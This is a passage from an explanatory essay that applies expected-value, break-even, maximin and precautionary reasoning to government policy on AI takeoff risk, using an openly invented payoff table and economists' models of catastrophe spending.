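The method has a serious weakness when experts disagree. Lohn gives the example of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If each expert is undecided about the remainder, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If each instead counts the remainder as evidence against catastrophe, it is about 3% or 4%, depending on which standard rule the analyst uses to combine their views. Lohn admits that the rules can give strange results, and that experts may be no better at judging evidence than at judging probabilities. Belief and Plausibility are also not always lower and upper bounds on a probability, especially when sources conflict.

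High Plausibility can also mislead politicians. When people know very little, almost everything is plausible, including that a licensing agency will abuse its powers. An official who raises their estimate of the risk from AI because so little is known should also raise their estimate of the risks of restriction.

### When to use a point estimate, a range or neither

An analyst should first define the event precisely enough that people can later tell whether it happened. "AI goes badly" is too vague, but "growth in effective compute triples by 2029" works if people agree on how to measure it. She should then ask where the probability comes from, and how much it would change if a competent person used different data or a different method.

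A point estimate is reasonable when it rests on many similar cases or a well-tested model, and other sensible methods give nearly the same answer. Estimates for car accidents and asteroid impacts meet this standard. Forecasts of some near-term AI milestones may also meet it, if the forecasters have a track record on similar questions. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasts of that kind.

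If the evidence rules out some probabilities but leaves a wide gap, she should use a range and compare the policies at both ends. If the same policy is best at both ends, she can choose it without settling the exact probability. Otherwise, the decision depends on which adviser she believes, and averaging their estimates of 2% and 60% would hide this by giving 31%, a figure neither adviser accepts.

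She should use neither when the range covers nearly every probability from 0 to 1, or when its ends reflect the temperament of the people she asked more than their knowledge. Estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 are close to this case, so policies aimed at preventing extinction need either a decision rule that works without probabilities or a justification that doesn't depend on this one.

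The probability of a fast takeoff should be expressed as a range, though a wide one. Suppose an official judges the evidence to be [0.1, 0.4, 0.5], with no conflict among her sources. Her range is then 10% to 60%. She doesn't have to choose a single number from that range until she knows whether it includes the probability at which Resilience and Hedge would tie.

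## Expected value and the break-even probability

To find a policy's *expected value*, an analyst multiplies its score in each future by the probability of that future and adds up the results. The rule is to pick the policy with the highest total. If p is the probability of a fast takeoff and 1 − p the probability of a slow one, the payoff table gives:

- **Resilience:** 100(1 − p) − 500p = 100 − 600p
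- **Hedge:** 80(1 − p) − 250p = 80 − 330p
- **Restriction:** −100(1 − p) − 150p = −100 − 50p

Resilience comes out ahead when a fast takeoff is very unlikely. But each extra percentage point of p costs it 6 points, compared with 3.3 for Hedge and 0.5 for Restriction, so the lead changes twice. Resilience and Hedge tie when

100 − 600p = 80 − 330p, so p = 20/270 ≈ 7.4%.

Hedge and Restriction tie when

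80 − 330p = −100 − 50p, so p = 180/280 ≈ 64.3%.

Resilience therefore wins below 7.4%, Hedge wins from there to 64.3%, and Restriction wins above that.

The official who put the probability between 10% and 60% can choose Hedge, because it has the highest expected value across her whole range. The two advisers still disagree about whether to adopt it. At 2%, Resilience averages 88 and Hedge about 73. At 60%, Hedge averages −118, Restriction −130 and Resilience −260, so on these numbers even the more worried adviser would not choose Restriction.

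Averaging over outcomes is easier to justify for an insurer with a million customers than for a takeoff that happens once. Defenders of the rule rely on Savage's theorem, which also covers single decisions. They also say that caution belongs in the scores. If people dread a loss of 500 more than five times as much as a loss of 100, the analyst should score the larger loss below −500 and then average as before.

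### The break-even formula

The tie between any two policies follows a simple pattern. Let c be the extra cost of the more cautious policy if takeoff is slow, and b its extra benefit if takeoff is fast. Choosing it gains b with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p, so it has the higher expected value when

pb > (1 − p)c, or p > c/(c + b).

The *break-even probability* is c/(c + b). For Hedge against Resilience, c is 100 − 80 = 20 and b is 500 − 250 = 250, which gives 20/270 again. The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of b to c. It is 10% if the benefit is nine times the cost and 1% if the benefit is 99 times the cost.

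An official who uses the formula needs to know only whether p is above or below the threshold. Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even analysis to regulators who cannot estimate a benefit. They ask how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost, and a lower or upper bound on the benefit is often enough to tell whether it is that large.

### The asymmetric-cost argument as a formula

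AI Futures Project makes an argument that closely fits this formula, though it never writes the formula down. Its members object to the idea that, under enough uncertainty, "you should act as if you're certain that it's safe", which amounts to replacing an unknown p with zero. They accept that distant dangers are harder to foresee and prevent, which makes b smaller, but not small enough to ignore. They conclude that it can still be "positive value to take some basic common-sense steps" (a low c) against sufficiently dire risks (a high b).

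The sceptics accept some steps of this kind. In their joint essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, both camps want more research on making AI systems do what people intend and oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. If a measure also causes no net loss in a slow takeoff, c is zero or negative, and the decision doesn't require an estimate of p.

The argument goes wrong when someone uses it to defend a burdensome measure by comparing it only with doing nothing. Suppose p, the probability of a fast takeoff, is 40%. Neglect, the dominated policy that scores 60 in a slow takeoff and −600 in a fast one, then averages −204, while Restriction averages −120. A campaigner could truthfully say that Restriction beats doing nothing, and that it does so whenever p is above 160/610, or about 26%. Restriction also beats Resilience, which averages −140, but Hedge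 beats all three with an average of −52.

Moving from Hedge to Restriction gains 100 points if takeoff is fast and loses 180 if it is slow, so the move raises expected value only if p exceeds 64.3%. A government should rank the undominated policies by how much they give up in a slow takeoff and compare each one with the policy before it. The asymmetric-cost argument supports moving to the next policy only if that move raises expected value.

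Opponents of restriction can make the same mistake in reverse. Resilience beats Restriction whenever p is below 36.4%, but that doesn't justify choosing Resilience when p is 20%, because Hedge beats both there.

### A cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, use expected value to argue that the United States should spend more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They use the cost-benefit methods that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution, and they give no weight to the trillions of people who might live in the far future. A government that treated the loss of those people as overwhelmingly bad would have to impose extreme burdens on its citizens today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject this.

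Their package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. With a world population below 9 billion, such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine Americans, so for a population of 330 million the package saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then treat the whole benefit as arriving at the end of the decade and discount it at 7% a year:

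$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost even on these cautious inputs. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, and that cut raises the ratio of benefits to costs above 5. If they also value a life at $11.8 million and discount at 3%, the ratio rises above 20.

The result depends heavily on the 0.1-point reduction in risk, for which they offer little direct evidence. They ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Break-even analysis makes this claim easier to judge. On their cautious inputs, $400 billion is worth spending if the package prevents a catastrophe in more than about one world in 1,600.

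Of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $300 billion would go on biological threats and only up to $10 billion on AI safety and governance. The AI spending has to pass the test by itself, because otherwise a good pandemic programme could make the whole package worthwhile even if the AI programme were useless. The break-even probability for $10 billion is low, at about 1 in 65,000. But the AI money would go on research grants and work on institutions, which resemble a cheap hedge. The calculation doesn't include the cost of a licensing regime that slows a whole industry.

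The method also rules out some policies. Shulman and Thornley mention a hypothetical measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 points. On their cautious inputs, it would be too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could reasonably share the cost.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Economists have also modeled AI that brings both rapid growth and some chance of extinction. The probability in these models is the chance that AI kills everyone, not the chance of a fast takeoff, but the break-even logic is the same. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones supposes that AI would make consumption grow by 10% a year, with a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. From the figures that American agencies use, he estimates that people today value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. The expected loss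 from another year of AI is then 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so society should go ahead. At a 2% risk the expected loss is 12%, so society should stop at once.

If the risk is 1%, the stopping point depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income falls as people get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, it is optimal to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer if they survive and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. Jones says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. The large difference between the two results comes from a technical assumption that few ministers would notice.

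In Jones's second model, the risk comes all at once and AI raises growth from 2% to 10%. The highest chance of extinction at which deployment is still worthwhile is about 35% if each doubling of consumption adds almost as much value as the last, and 4.9% if it adds half as much. Infinite consumption would raise the second figure only to 7.1%, because people who are already rich gain little from more. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises to 29%, because longer lives do not lose their value the way extra income does. Giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, but can raise it above 90% if AI also extends their lives.

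Jones compares deployment with going without AI, so his model has no row for Hedge. He acknowledges that it may be better to delay until safety work has lowered the risk. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of pausing for safety work. It also allows the economy to grow without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk* (Jones, 2025) takes AI's arrival as given and asks what share of national income should go to making it safer. The baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, of which spending could remove at most half. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. Under these assumptions, the optimal budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which for the United States is more than $4 trillion a year. Like Shulman and Thornley, Jones reaches this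 result without counting future generations. Counting just one, the same size as the present population, raises the figure to 29.5%.

The budget is so large because agencies value an American life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. But in the model spending is worthwhile only if

effectiveness × years of spending × value of the removable risk > 1,

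where effectiveness is the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and the last term is a fraction of a year's GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the product would fall to 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. A risk of 0.1% would have the same result.

Jones ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The right budget averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in 33.1% of the runs. Those runs combine a low risk with ineffective spending, and nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. His model gives good reason to think the right budget could be large, but it is a much weaker guide to what the budget should be.

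### When it pays to wait

A government can also pay to find out more before it commits itself. Suppose p is 30%, so that Hedge is the best policy with an average of −19. With a perfect forecast, the government could choose Resilience whenever takeoff was going to be slow and Restriction whenever it was going to be fast, for an average of

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25.

The forecast is therefore worth up to 44 points. Real forecasts are worth less, and a forecast that couldn't change the decision is worth nothing. For example, moving p from 30% to 40% might take years of research, and Hedge would still rank first.

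Observation resolves some uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled whether it would. They think research can similarly show whether the assumptions behind a catastrophe from misaligned AI are true. AI Futures Project replies that certainty may come too late.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a society that learns over time how harmful a new technology is. The best course in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, which Gans (2024) describes as a precautionary motive for delay. According to the abstract of the published version, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly if the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. A technology that quickly becomes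 more useful also becomes more dangerous, so there is more to gain from learning about it first. Companies in the model adopt too fast because they don't bear all the damage, and a uniform rule across sectors usually isn't enough to correct this. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favour a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular sectors.

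Their result relies on society learning over time. But people discover many harms only by using a technology, so delaying adoption also delays learning about those harms. Both camps agree in their joint essay that the spread of AI through the economy helps people understand its risks. Slow adoption makes more sense where laboratory tests or small trials can reveal the danger than where the danger appears only after millions of people use a product.

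Whether the government should wait also depends on what it can undo. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that delaying an irreversible step has extra value when more information is coming. They were writing about the development of wild land, but the argument also applies to open-weight releases, which are irreversible too.

The payoff table can show how much this matters. Keep p at 30%, and let w be the chance that a fast takeoff gives a usable warning. Suppose that after a warning either Resilience or Hedge can switch to Restriction and still reach −150. Then

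Resilience averages −80 + 105w, and

Hedge averages −19 + 30w.

Starting with Resilience and waiting for a warning is better only if w is above 81%. If the models already released limit what a late switch can achieve, so that a government that began with Resilience reaches only −400, its average becomes −80 + 30w, and Hedge stays 61 points ahead however reliable the warning is.

Caution can also have irreversible effects. A licensing agency may keep its powers after the reason for them has gone, and people may die while a medicine is delayed. The preparations that Winter and Bullock recommend take years, so waiting to begin them could be irreversible too. It is sensible to postpone irreversible releases while the evidence is improving, but to begin slow preparations before it has improved.

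### How much depends on the scores

The break-even probabilities are only as reliable as the scores used to calculate them, however precise they look. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Assumption | Hedge overtakes Resilience at | Restriction overtakes Hedge at |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original table | 7.4% | 64.3% |
| Hedge scores 95 in a slow takeoff | 2.0% | 66.1% |
| Hedge scores −400 in a fast takeoff | 16.7% | 41.9% |
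| Restriction scores 0 in a slow takeoff | 7.4% | 44.4% |
| All three losses in a fast takeoff are ten times larger | 0.8% | 15.3% |

If Hedge costs as little as Winter and Bullock expect, the adviser who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 2% has almost no reason to oppose it. The case for Hedge over Resilience is therefore fairly robust, unless Hedge does much less good than the table assumes. The case against Restriction is less robust. If losses are ten times larger, Restriction is the better choice at any probability above 15.3%, which covers most of the official's 10% to 60% range. People who think a fast takeoff could end in extinction will want to assume losses at least that large.

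Adding the third future pushes the other way. Let q be the probability of a slow takeoff in which central control fails or is abused. Restriction then beats Hedge only if

p > (180 + 470q)/280.

Since p and q can't add up to more than 1, no value of p is high enough once q exceeds about 13%. On the original scores, an official who sees a one-in-seven chance that licensing powers will fail or be abused should reject Restriction, whatever she thinks about takeoff. An advocate of restriction would do better to design safeguards against abuse than to argue for a higher p.

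### Fat tails

Nothing obvious stops an analyst from making the losses a hundred or a million times larger than in the last row of the table. Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gave conditions under which the expected loss has no limit.

One condition is a *fat tail*, which means that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. Suppose a loss of 1,000 has a probability of 1%, and each loss ten times as large is half as likely. The contributions to the expected loss are then

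1,000 × 1% = 10,

10,000 × 0.5% = 50,

100,000 × 0.25% = 250,

and so on, so the total grows without end. If each tenfold loss were instead a hundred times less likely, the contributions would shrink and the total would settle down. Weitzman argued that fat tails are natural when people have little data, because they are unsure how widely outcomes vary as well as where the average lies.

His other condition is that the value people place on extra consumption, such as a loaf of bread, rises without limit as they approach having nothing. The usual economic formulas meet this condition. Together, the two conditions imply that society should sacrifice almost everything today to secure a little more for the worst possible futures. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

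The economist William Nordhaus replied that the result requires both a fat tail and an unlimited value for that last loaf. An unlimited value would mean that people would give up almost anything to avoid the tiniest chance of ruin, and they plainly don't. Robert Pindyck, another economist, showed that the infinity disappears once that value has a ceiling. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one, or more. Weitzman accepted that an analyst has to set a limit somewhere, but warned that the answer then depends heavily on that limit, which nobody knows how to set.

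Jones avoids unlimited losses by treating death as a finite loss, and the payoff table avoids them by stopping at −500. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they account for much of the effect that people tend to attribute to p. Restriction might also have a fat tail if it made a permanent dictatorship possible. If both restricting and not restricting carried unlimited losses, their expected values couldn't be compared. Weitzman's theorem is a good reason to test larger losses, but it doesn't show that the benefits of any particular restriction outweigh its harms.

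### Freedoms that are hard to price

The scores for restriction don't account for violating the principle that a state must not limit freedom because of disputed beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor see no clear way to quantify that violation.

Break-even analysis can partly solve this problem. Let x be the number of points that the violation subtracts, whichever future arrives. Restriction is then better than Hedge only if p is above (180 + x)/280. For an official who puts p at 80%, this means x must be below 44. She still doesn't know what the freedom is worth, but she can now ask a parliament the narrower question of whether the violation is as bad as losing nearly half the gains from a few decades of AI. If x is 100 or more, Hedge is at least as good as Restriction at every probability.

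Some people will refuse to name any x because they think a state has no right to trade the principle away for points. For them, the principle limits which policies may enter the table, and expected value can only rank the ones that remain. This position is coherent, but anyone who holds it has to apply it consistently. AI Futures Project asks whether Narayanan and Kapoor's own wish to stop AI from entrenching discrimination would pass the test, since people also disagree about what counts as discrimination and what the state should do about it.

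## Maximin: judging policies by their worst case

In break-even analysis, an official still has to judge whether the probability of a fast takeoff is above or below some threshold. *Maximin* uses no probabilities. The official finds the worst score each policy could get and picks the policy whose worst score is highest.

In the two-future table, Resilience, Hedge and Restriction all do worst in a fast takeoff, where they score −500, −250 and −150. Maximin therefore favours Restriction. Restriction scores 200 points less than Resilience in a slow takeoff, but this doesn't affect the result.

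Suppose she adds the future in which takeoff is slow and central control fails or is abused. Restriction's worst score becomes −600, and Hedge wins with −250, even though she has only made her list of futures longer and nobody has learned anything new about AI.

Adding a fourth future can make Resilience rank first. Suppose takeoff is fast and the government uses its powers over AI against its own citizens. Hedge and Restriction both give a government such powers, so let them score −650 and −800, and Resilience −550. These figures, like the others, are invented.

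| Futures on the list | Resilience | Hedge | Restriction | Maximin choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Slow takeoff and fast takeoff | −500 | −250 | −150 | Restriction |
| The same, plus failed or abused control in a slow takeoff | −500 | −250 | −600 | Hedge |
| The same, plus abused powers in a fast takeoff | −550 | −650 | −800 | Resilience |

### Which futures belong on the list

Every decision rule is limited to what the economists Dominitz and Manski call "known unknowns" in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), but maximin depends on the list of futures more than most. An expected-value calculation gives an unlikely future little weight. Maximin counts it fully or not at all, depending on whether it is on the list, so an official who leaves out a future because it seems far-fetched has already made a judgement about its probability. Sunstein notes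 this puzzle in the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's version of the rule, which considers only credible threats.

She should at least apply the same standard to every future when deciding which ones to list. Fast takeoff is on the list because informed people expect it and can explain how it might happen. The same is true of a failure of central control. Winter and Bullock, who want governments to prepare to regulate AI, expect it to be unusually hard to regulate well, even compared with earlier technologies that governments often regulated badly. It is hard to think of a standard that would include a fast takeoff but exclude a failure of central control, so anyone who uses maximin to defend Restriction has to explain why the second row of the table is wrong.

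The result also depends on how she divides up the futures. The −150 for Restriction summarizes a range of fast takeoffs, some of which might go well and others of which might kill everyone. If she gives extinction its own column and scores it at −1,000 under every policy, all three worst cases are equal, and maximin can't separate the policies. A licensing law that halved the chance of extinction would get no credit for it. She could compare the second-worst outcomes instead, but those also depend on how she drew the columns. This is a serious problem for using maximin to guard against extinction, because most proposals for preventing extinction would reduce its probability, which maximin ignores.

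### Rawls's three conditions

The philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous, but in *A Theory of Justice* (1999) he calls it "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". He does argue that people choosing the basic principles of their society, without knowing what place they will have in it, would choose as if an enemy were going to assign their places. Economists also use "maximin" for Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the worst-off members of society. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he stressed that this is very different from the decision rule and defended the principle on separate grounds.

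Rawls gives three conditions that make the decision rule plausible, and says they work best in combination:

- The chooser has good reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities.
- She cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees her.
- The options she rejects could lead to outcomes that she could hardly accept.

AI policy comes fairly close to meeting Rawls's condition about probabilities. Estimates of extinction by 2100 are about as insecure as any he could have had in mind, though the evidence on takeoff speed rules out some probabilities. He adds that distrusting probability estimates is especially reasonable when a decision is fundamental and the chooser has to justify it to others. Narayanan and Kapoor reject extinction forecasts for much the same reason. Their argument lends some support to maximin, though they would probably dislike the rule, because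 someone who thinks no probability of catastrophe is usable can't dismiss catastrophe as too improbable to worry about.

The condition about unacceptable outcomes is easy to meet, since a fast takeoff could end in extinction. But a licensing regime that became a permanent dictatorship would also be hard to accept, so this condition doesn't favour Restriction over the alternatives.

Strictly speaking, none of the three policies meets the remaining condition, that little is lost by playing safe, and this weakens the case for maximin. In Rawls's example the guaranteed minimum is satisfactory, because people who choose his principles keep their basic liberties whatever happens and give up only the chance of extra wealth or status. In the payoff table, maximin guarantees −150 with two futures and −250 with three. Both are far below the level of today's society, and any government would care a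 great deal about doing better.

Under a looser reading, we measure how much a cautious policy gives up if the danger never arrives. Compared with Resilience, Hedge gives up 20 points in a slow takeoff, and Restriction gives up 200. An outright halt could give up even more. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a treaty forbidding work that makes material progress towards superintelligence. A nation would risk human extinction by wrongly refusing to sign, but if it wrongly signed, it would risk losing AI's economic, military, political, scientific and medical benefits, and could fall behind countries that stayed out or cheated.

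Those losses are large. A supporter of the treaty can reply that extinction is final, whereas a later generation could restart the research, so most of the benefits would be delayed rather than lost. This reply is reasonable for economic growth but less persuasive for medicine, since patients who die during the delay never benefit.

### Tokson's case for maximin regulation

Tokson, a law professor, thinks AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin. He imagines an agency whose scientists report that a new technology could do enormous harm. They can't quantify the risk precisely, but most researchers in the field believe the technology is remarkably dangerous. Tokson thinks it would be absurd for the agency to wait for exact numbers. When a technology's effects are uncertain and it carries a non-trivial risk of catastrophe, he argues, policymakers should choose the approach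 whose worst outcome is least bad. He concludes that meaningful regulation of AI is better than either leaving it alone or waiting to see what happens.

Maximin gives a good argument against doing nothing, at least while the list has only two futures. Neglect, the do-nothing policy, has a worst score of −600, and the other three policies all have better worst scores. But if the list includes failed control, Restriction's worst score is also −600, so maximin ranks a harsh licensing regime equal to doing nothing. A supporter of regulation therefore has to consider the worst case of regulation too.

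Tokson's example of a good law is SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. He calls it a small step in the right direction. (The state's governor vetoed it soon afterwards.) A law like that is much closer to Hedge than to Restriction. Tokson also accepts that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers think the benefits it blocks probably outweigh the harms. This concession is sensible, but it brings back the rough probabilities that maximin was supposed to avoid.

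*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle, a precautionary rule for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The paper argues that AI's worst case would justify regulation even without conclusive evidence of the threat. Sunstein is more cautious about when to use maximin.

### Sunstein's objections and answers

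Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, considers the rule generally bad for regulators because it is likely to make people worse off. He lists four situations in which it is attractive. In two, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may well recommend the same precautions, because the catastrophe is either reasonably likely or so bad that even a small chance of it justifies the cost. The other two are when nobody can assign probabilities and when the risks have fat tails. Even then, he sees difficulties if the precautions are very expensive or eliminate very large gains.

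Sunstein's later essay on Knightian uncertainty covers four objections to maximin, beginning with the charge that it is trivial. If people could remove an uncertain risk of catastrophe for a dollar, they would obviously pay, without needing a decision rule. Sunstein largely accepts this. In real disputes, precautions have large downsides. A government could reduce the worst risks of a pandemic by ordering everyone to stay at home indefinitely, and a country that eliminated the worst outcomes from AI would also give up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Rawls's condition that little is lost makes maximin easy to accept, but it excludes most of the decisions that people argue about.

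Economists have long objected that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion, who would give up any gain to avoid the slightest chance of a worse outcome. Sunstein illustrates this with two options. The first almost certainly brings great wealth and wellbeing but has a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible outcome. The second has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of an outcome just short of terrible. Maximin favours the second, which seems mad. Sunstein replies that maximin is meant for cases in which nobody knows the probabilities, and the example gives them. He admits that the objection regains some force when people know that the probability of the worst outcome is small. In the two-future table, for example, if an official knew that the chance of a fast takeoff was at most 1%, Resilience would average at least 94 and Restriction about −100, but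 maximin would still favour Restriction.

Rawls describes a related difficulty that doesn't depend on knowing the probabilities. One option yields either nothing or 1,000, and the other yields either 0.001 or 1. Maximin selects the second, giving up a possible 999 to gain a thousandth. Rawls replies that his principle of justice was not intended for such abstract possibilities. Policy choices are rarely that extreme, but maximin has the same flaw when applied to them. A policy that scored −249 in every future would rank above Hedge in the three-future table, even though it would do 329 points worse in a slow takeoff and only one point better in a fast one.

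Another objection is Friedman's claim that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign to events. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but nobody would conclude that the dogs know the odds. He also imagines an urn of 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions, where you win $1,000 if you draw a blue ball and pay $1,000 if you draw a green one. You can decide whether to play, but nobody could learn from your decision how many balls are blue.

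Sunstein gives the most weight to the objection that pure uncertainty is rare. He agrees that regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities, but thinks exotic cases do arise and we are living with some of them. An official who has a range for the probability of a fast takeoff throws away evidence if she uses a rule that ignores that range.

### How bad is the worst case, and what does avoiding it cost?

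Sunstein therefore suggests a rough test, which asks how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes and what a government loses by following maximin. Suppose one option could yield anything from −5 to 10 and another could yield anything from −6 to 15. Maximin favours the first. That choice may well be sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but if the difference is trivial, avoiding it isn't worth giving up the chance of five extra points.

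In the two-future table, moving from Resilience to Hedge improves the worst case by 250 points and loses 20 points if takeoff is slow. Moving from Hedge to Restriction improves the worst case by another 100 and loses 180 if takeoff is slow. The test clearly supports the move to Hedge and gives much weaker support to the move to Restriction. Break-even analysis uses the same gains and losses, so a person who accepts the move to Hedge is acting as if the chance of a fast takeoff were above 7.4%, even if she doesn't have that number in mind. People with very different guesses about that chance can agree on a move when the gain is more than twelve times the loss, but they have to argue about probabilities again when the gain is smaller than the loss.

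The test also helps when a society faces many dangers at once. Sunstein imagines one with 10, 20 or even 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, each expensive to prevent, and a similar number of lesser but still extremely bad hazards. If it spends everything on preventing one catastrophe, it may have nothing left for a lesser hazard with a 90% chance of happening. A government that followed maximin on AI would have trouble justifying not doing the same for pandemics and nuclear war.

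Sunstein also wants regulators to consider the best cases. New technologies sometimes offer what he calls miracles, outcomes with a low or unknown probability but an extraordinarily high payoff. He sees a place for *maximax*, the rule of picking the option with the best possible outcome, when the options have similar downsides. Resilience would win under maximax because it is the only policy that can reach 100, but its downside in a fast takeoff is twice as bad as Hedge's, so it doesn't meet his condition. He offers no formula for the hardest choices. If waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures against a possible catastrophe of unknown probability are reasonable, even if some turn out to be unnecessary.

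### The worst average over a range of probabilities

A milder rule lets an official use what she knows about the probabilities without pretending to know more. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn B holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Correctly guessing the colour of a drawn ball wins $100. People tend to be indifferent between the colours, but they would rather bet on urn A.

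No single probability can explain this. Someone who prefers to bet on black from urn A must think the chance of black from urn B is below 50%. If she also prefers to bet on red from urn A, she must think the chance of red from urn B is below 50% as well, but the two chances have to add up to 100%.

Gilboa and Schmeidler propose that she has a range of probabilities in mind and judges each bet by its lowest expected value over that range. If she thinks urn B could contain anywhere from 30 to 70 black balls, a bet on either colour is worth $30 at worst, while a bet on urn A is worth $50. In general,

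value of a policy = lowest expected value over all the probabilities in the range.

They prove that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses this way. Two of the conditions set the theory apart from ordinary expected value. One is a dislike of uncertainty, meaning that a person who is indifferent between two bets likes a mixture of them at least as much as either, because the mixture can act as a hedge. For example, half a bet on red and half a bet on black from urn B pays $50 for certain. The other is that mixing two options with the same sure payment, in the same proportion, doesn't change which she prefers. The theorem derives the range from a person's preferences, so an official can't use it to find out which range the evidence supports.

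The calculation is easy in the two-future table. Every policy's expected value falls as p, the probability of a fast takeoff, rises, so only the top of the range matters. Suppose the range is 0.1% to 25%, figures borrowed for illustration from the sceptical and worried groups' forecasts of extinction. At 25%, the policies score as follows:

- **Resilience:** 100 − 600 × 0.25 = −50
- **Hedge:** 80 − 330 × 0.25 = −2.5
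- **Restriction:** −100 − 50 × 0.25 = −112.5

Hedge wins. If the top of the range is only 5%, the scores are 70, 63.5 and −102.5, and Resilience wins. The choice still changes at the break-even probabilities of 7.4% and 64.3%, but these now apply to the top of the range. The rule gives the same answer as expected value when the range is a single probability, and the same answer as maximin when the range runs from 0% to 100%.

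This rule also handles extra futures better than plain maximin. Let q be the probability of a slow takeoff in which central control fails or is abused, and suppose that p could be as high as 80%. If the official ignores q, Restriction wins with −140 to Hedge's −184. If q could be as high as 10% at the same time, Hedge narrowly wins with −187 to Restriction's −190. If q could be at most 1%, Restriction would still win. Under plain maximin, adding this future to the list defeated Restriction, however unlikely the future was.

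Maximin's weakness is that the most worried adviser can determine the outcome. If nine advisers put p at 2% and a tenth puts it at 90%, an official who includes all their estimates in her range will choose Restriction. She has to decide whose estimates are credible, and campaigners on each side have a reason to exaggerate the danger they care about. Asking experts for their evidence, as Lohn suggests, would help her.

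*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two tests that can help her defend her choice. A choice is objectively rational if its expected value is at least as high as the alternative's for every probability in the range, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected value is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. With a range of 10% to 60%, Hedge passes both tests against both of its rivals, so nobody who accepts the range and the scores has grounds to object. With a range of 0.1% to 25%, Hedge passes only the subjective test against Resilience. An adviser who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 2% could correctly say that Resilience has the higher expected value at that probability.

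## The precautionary principle as a rule for AI

Legislators seldom mention maximin, but they often appeal to the *precautionary principle*, or "better safe than sorry". It emerged in West Germany in the 1970s as a response to acid rain and pollution of the North Sea. Its supporters point to asbestos, which regulators tolerated while nobody had proved it caused lung disease. Kaivanto (2025) counts more than twenty definitions in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, so two people can support the principle and still disagree about whether a company may release its next model.

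### What each version requires of a developer

Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, they would not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. By itself, this version doesn't require a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that builds the most advanced models, to take any particular action. It only prevents the company from rejecting a proposed safety test on the grounds that nobody has proved its model is dangerous. The company can still argue that the test is too expensive or wouldn't work. The Californian and New York laws that make developers publish their policies on catastrophic risk fit this version, whether or not their drafters intended it.

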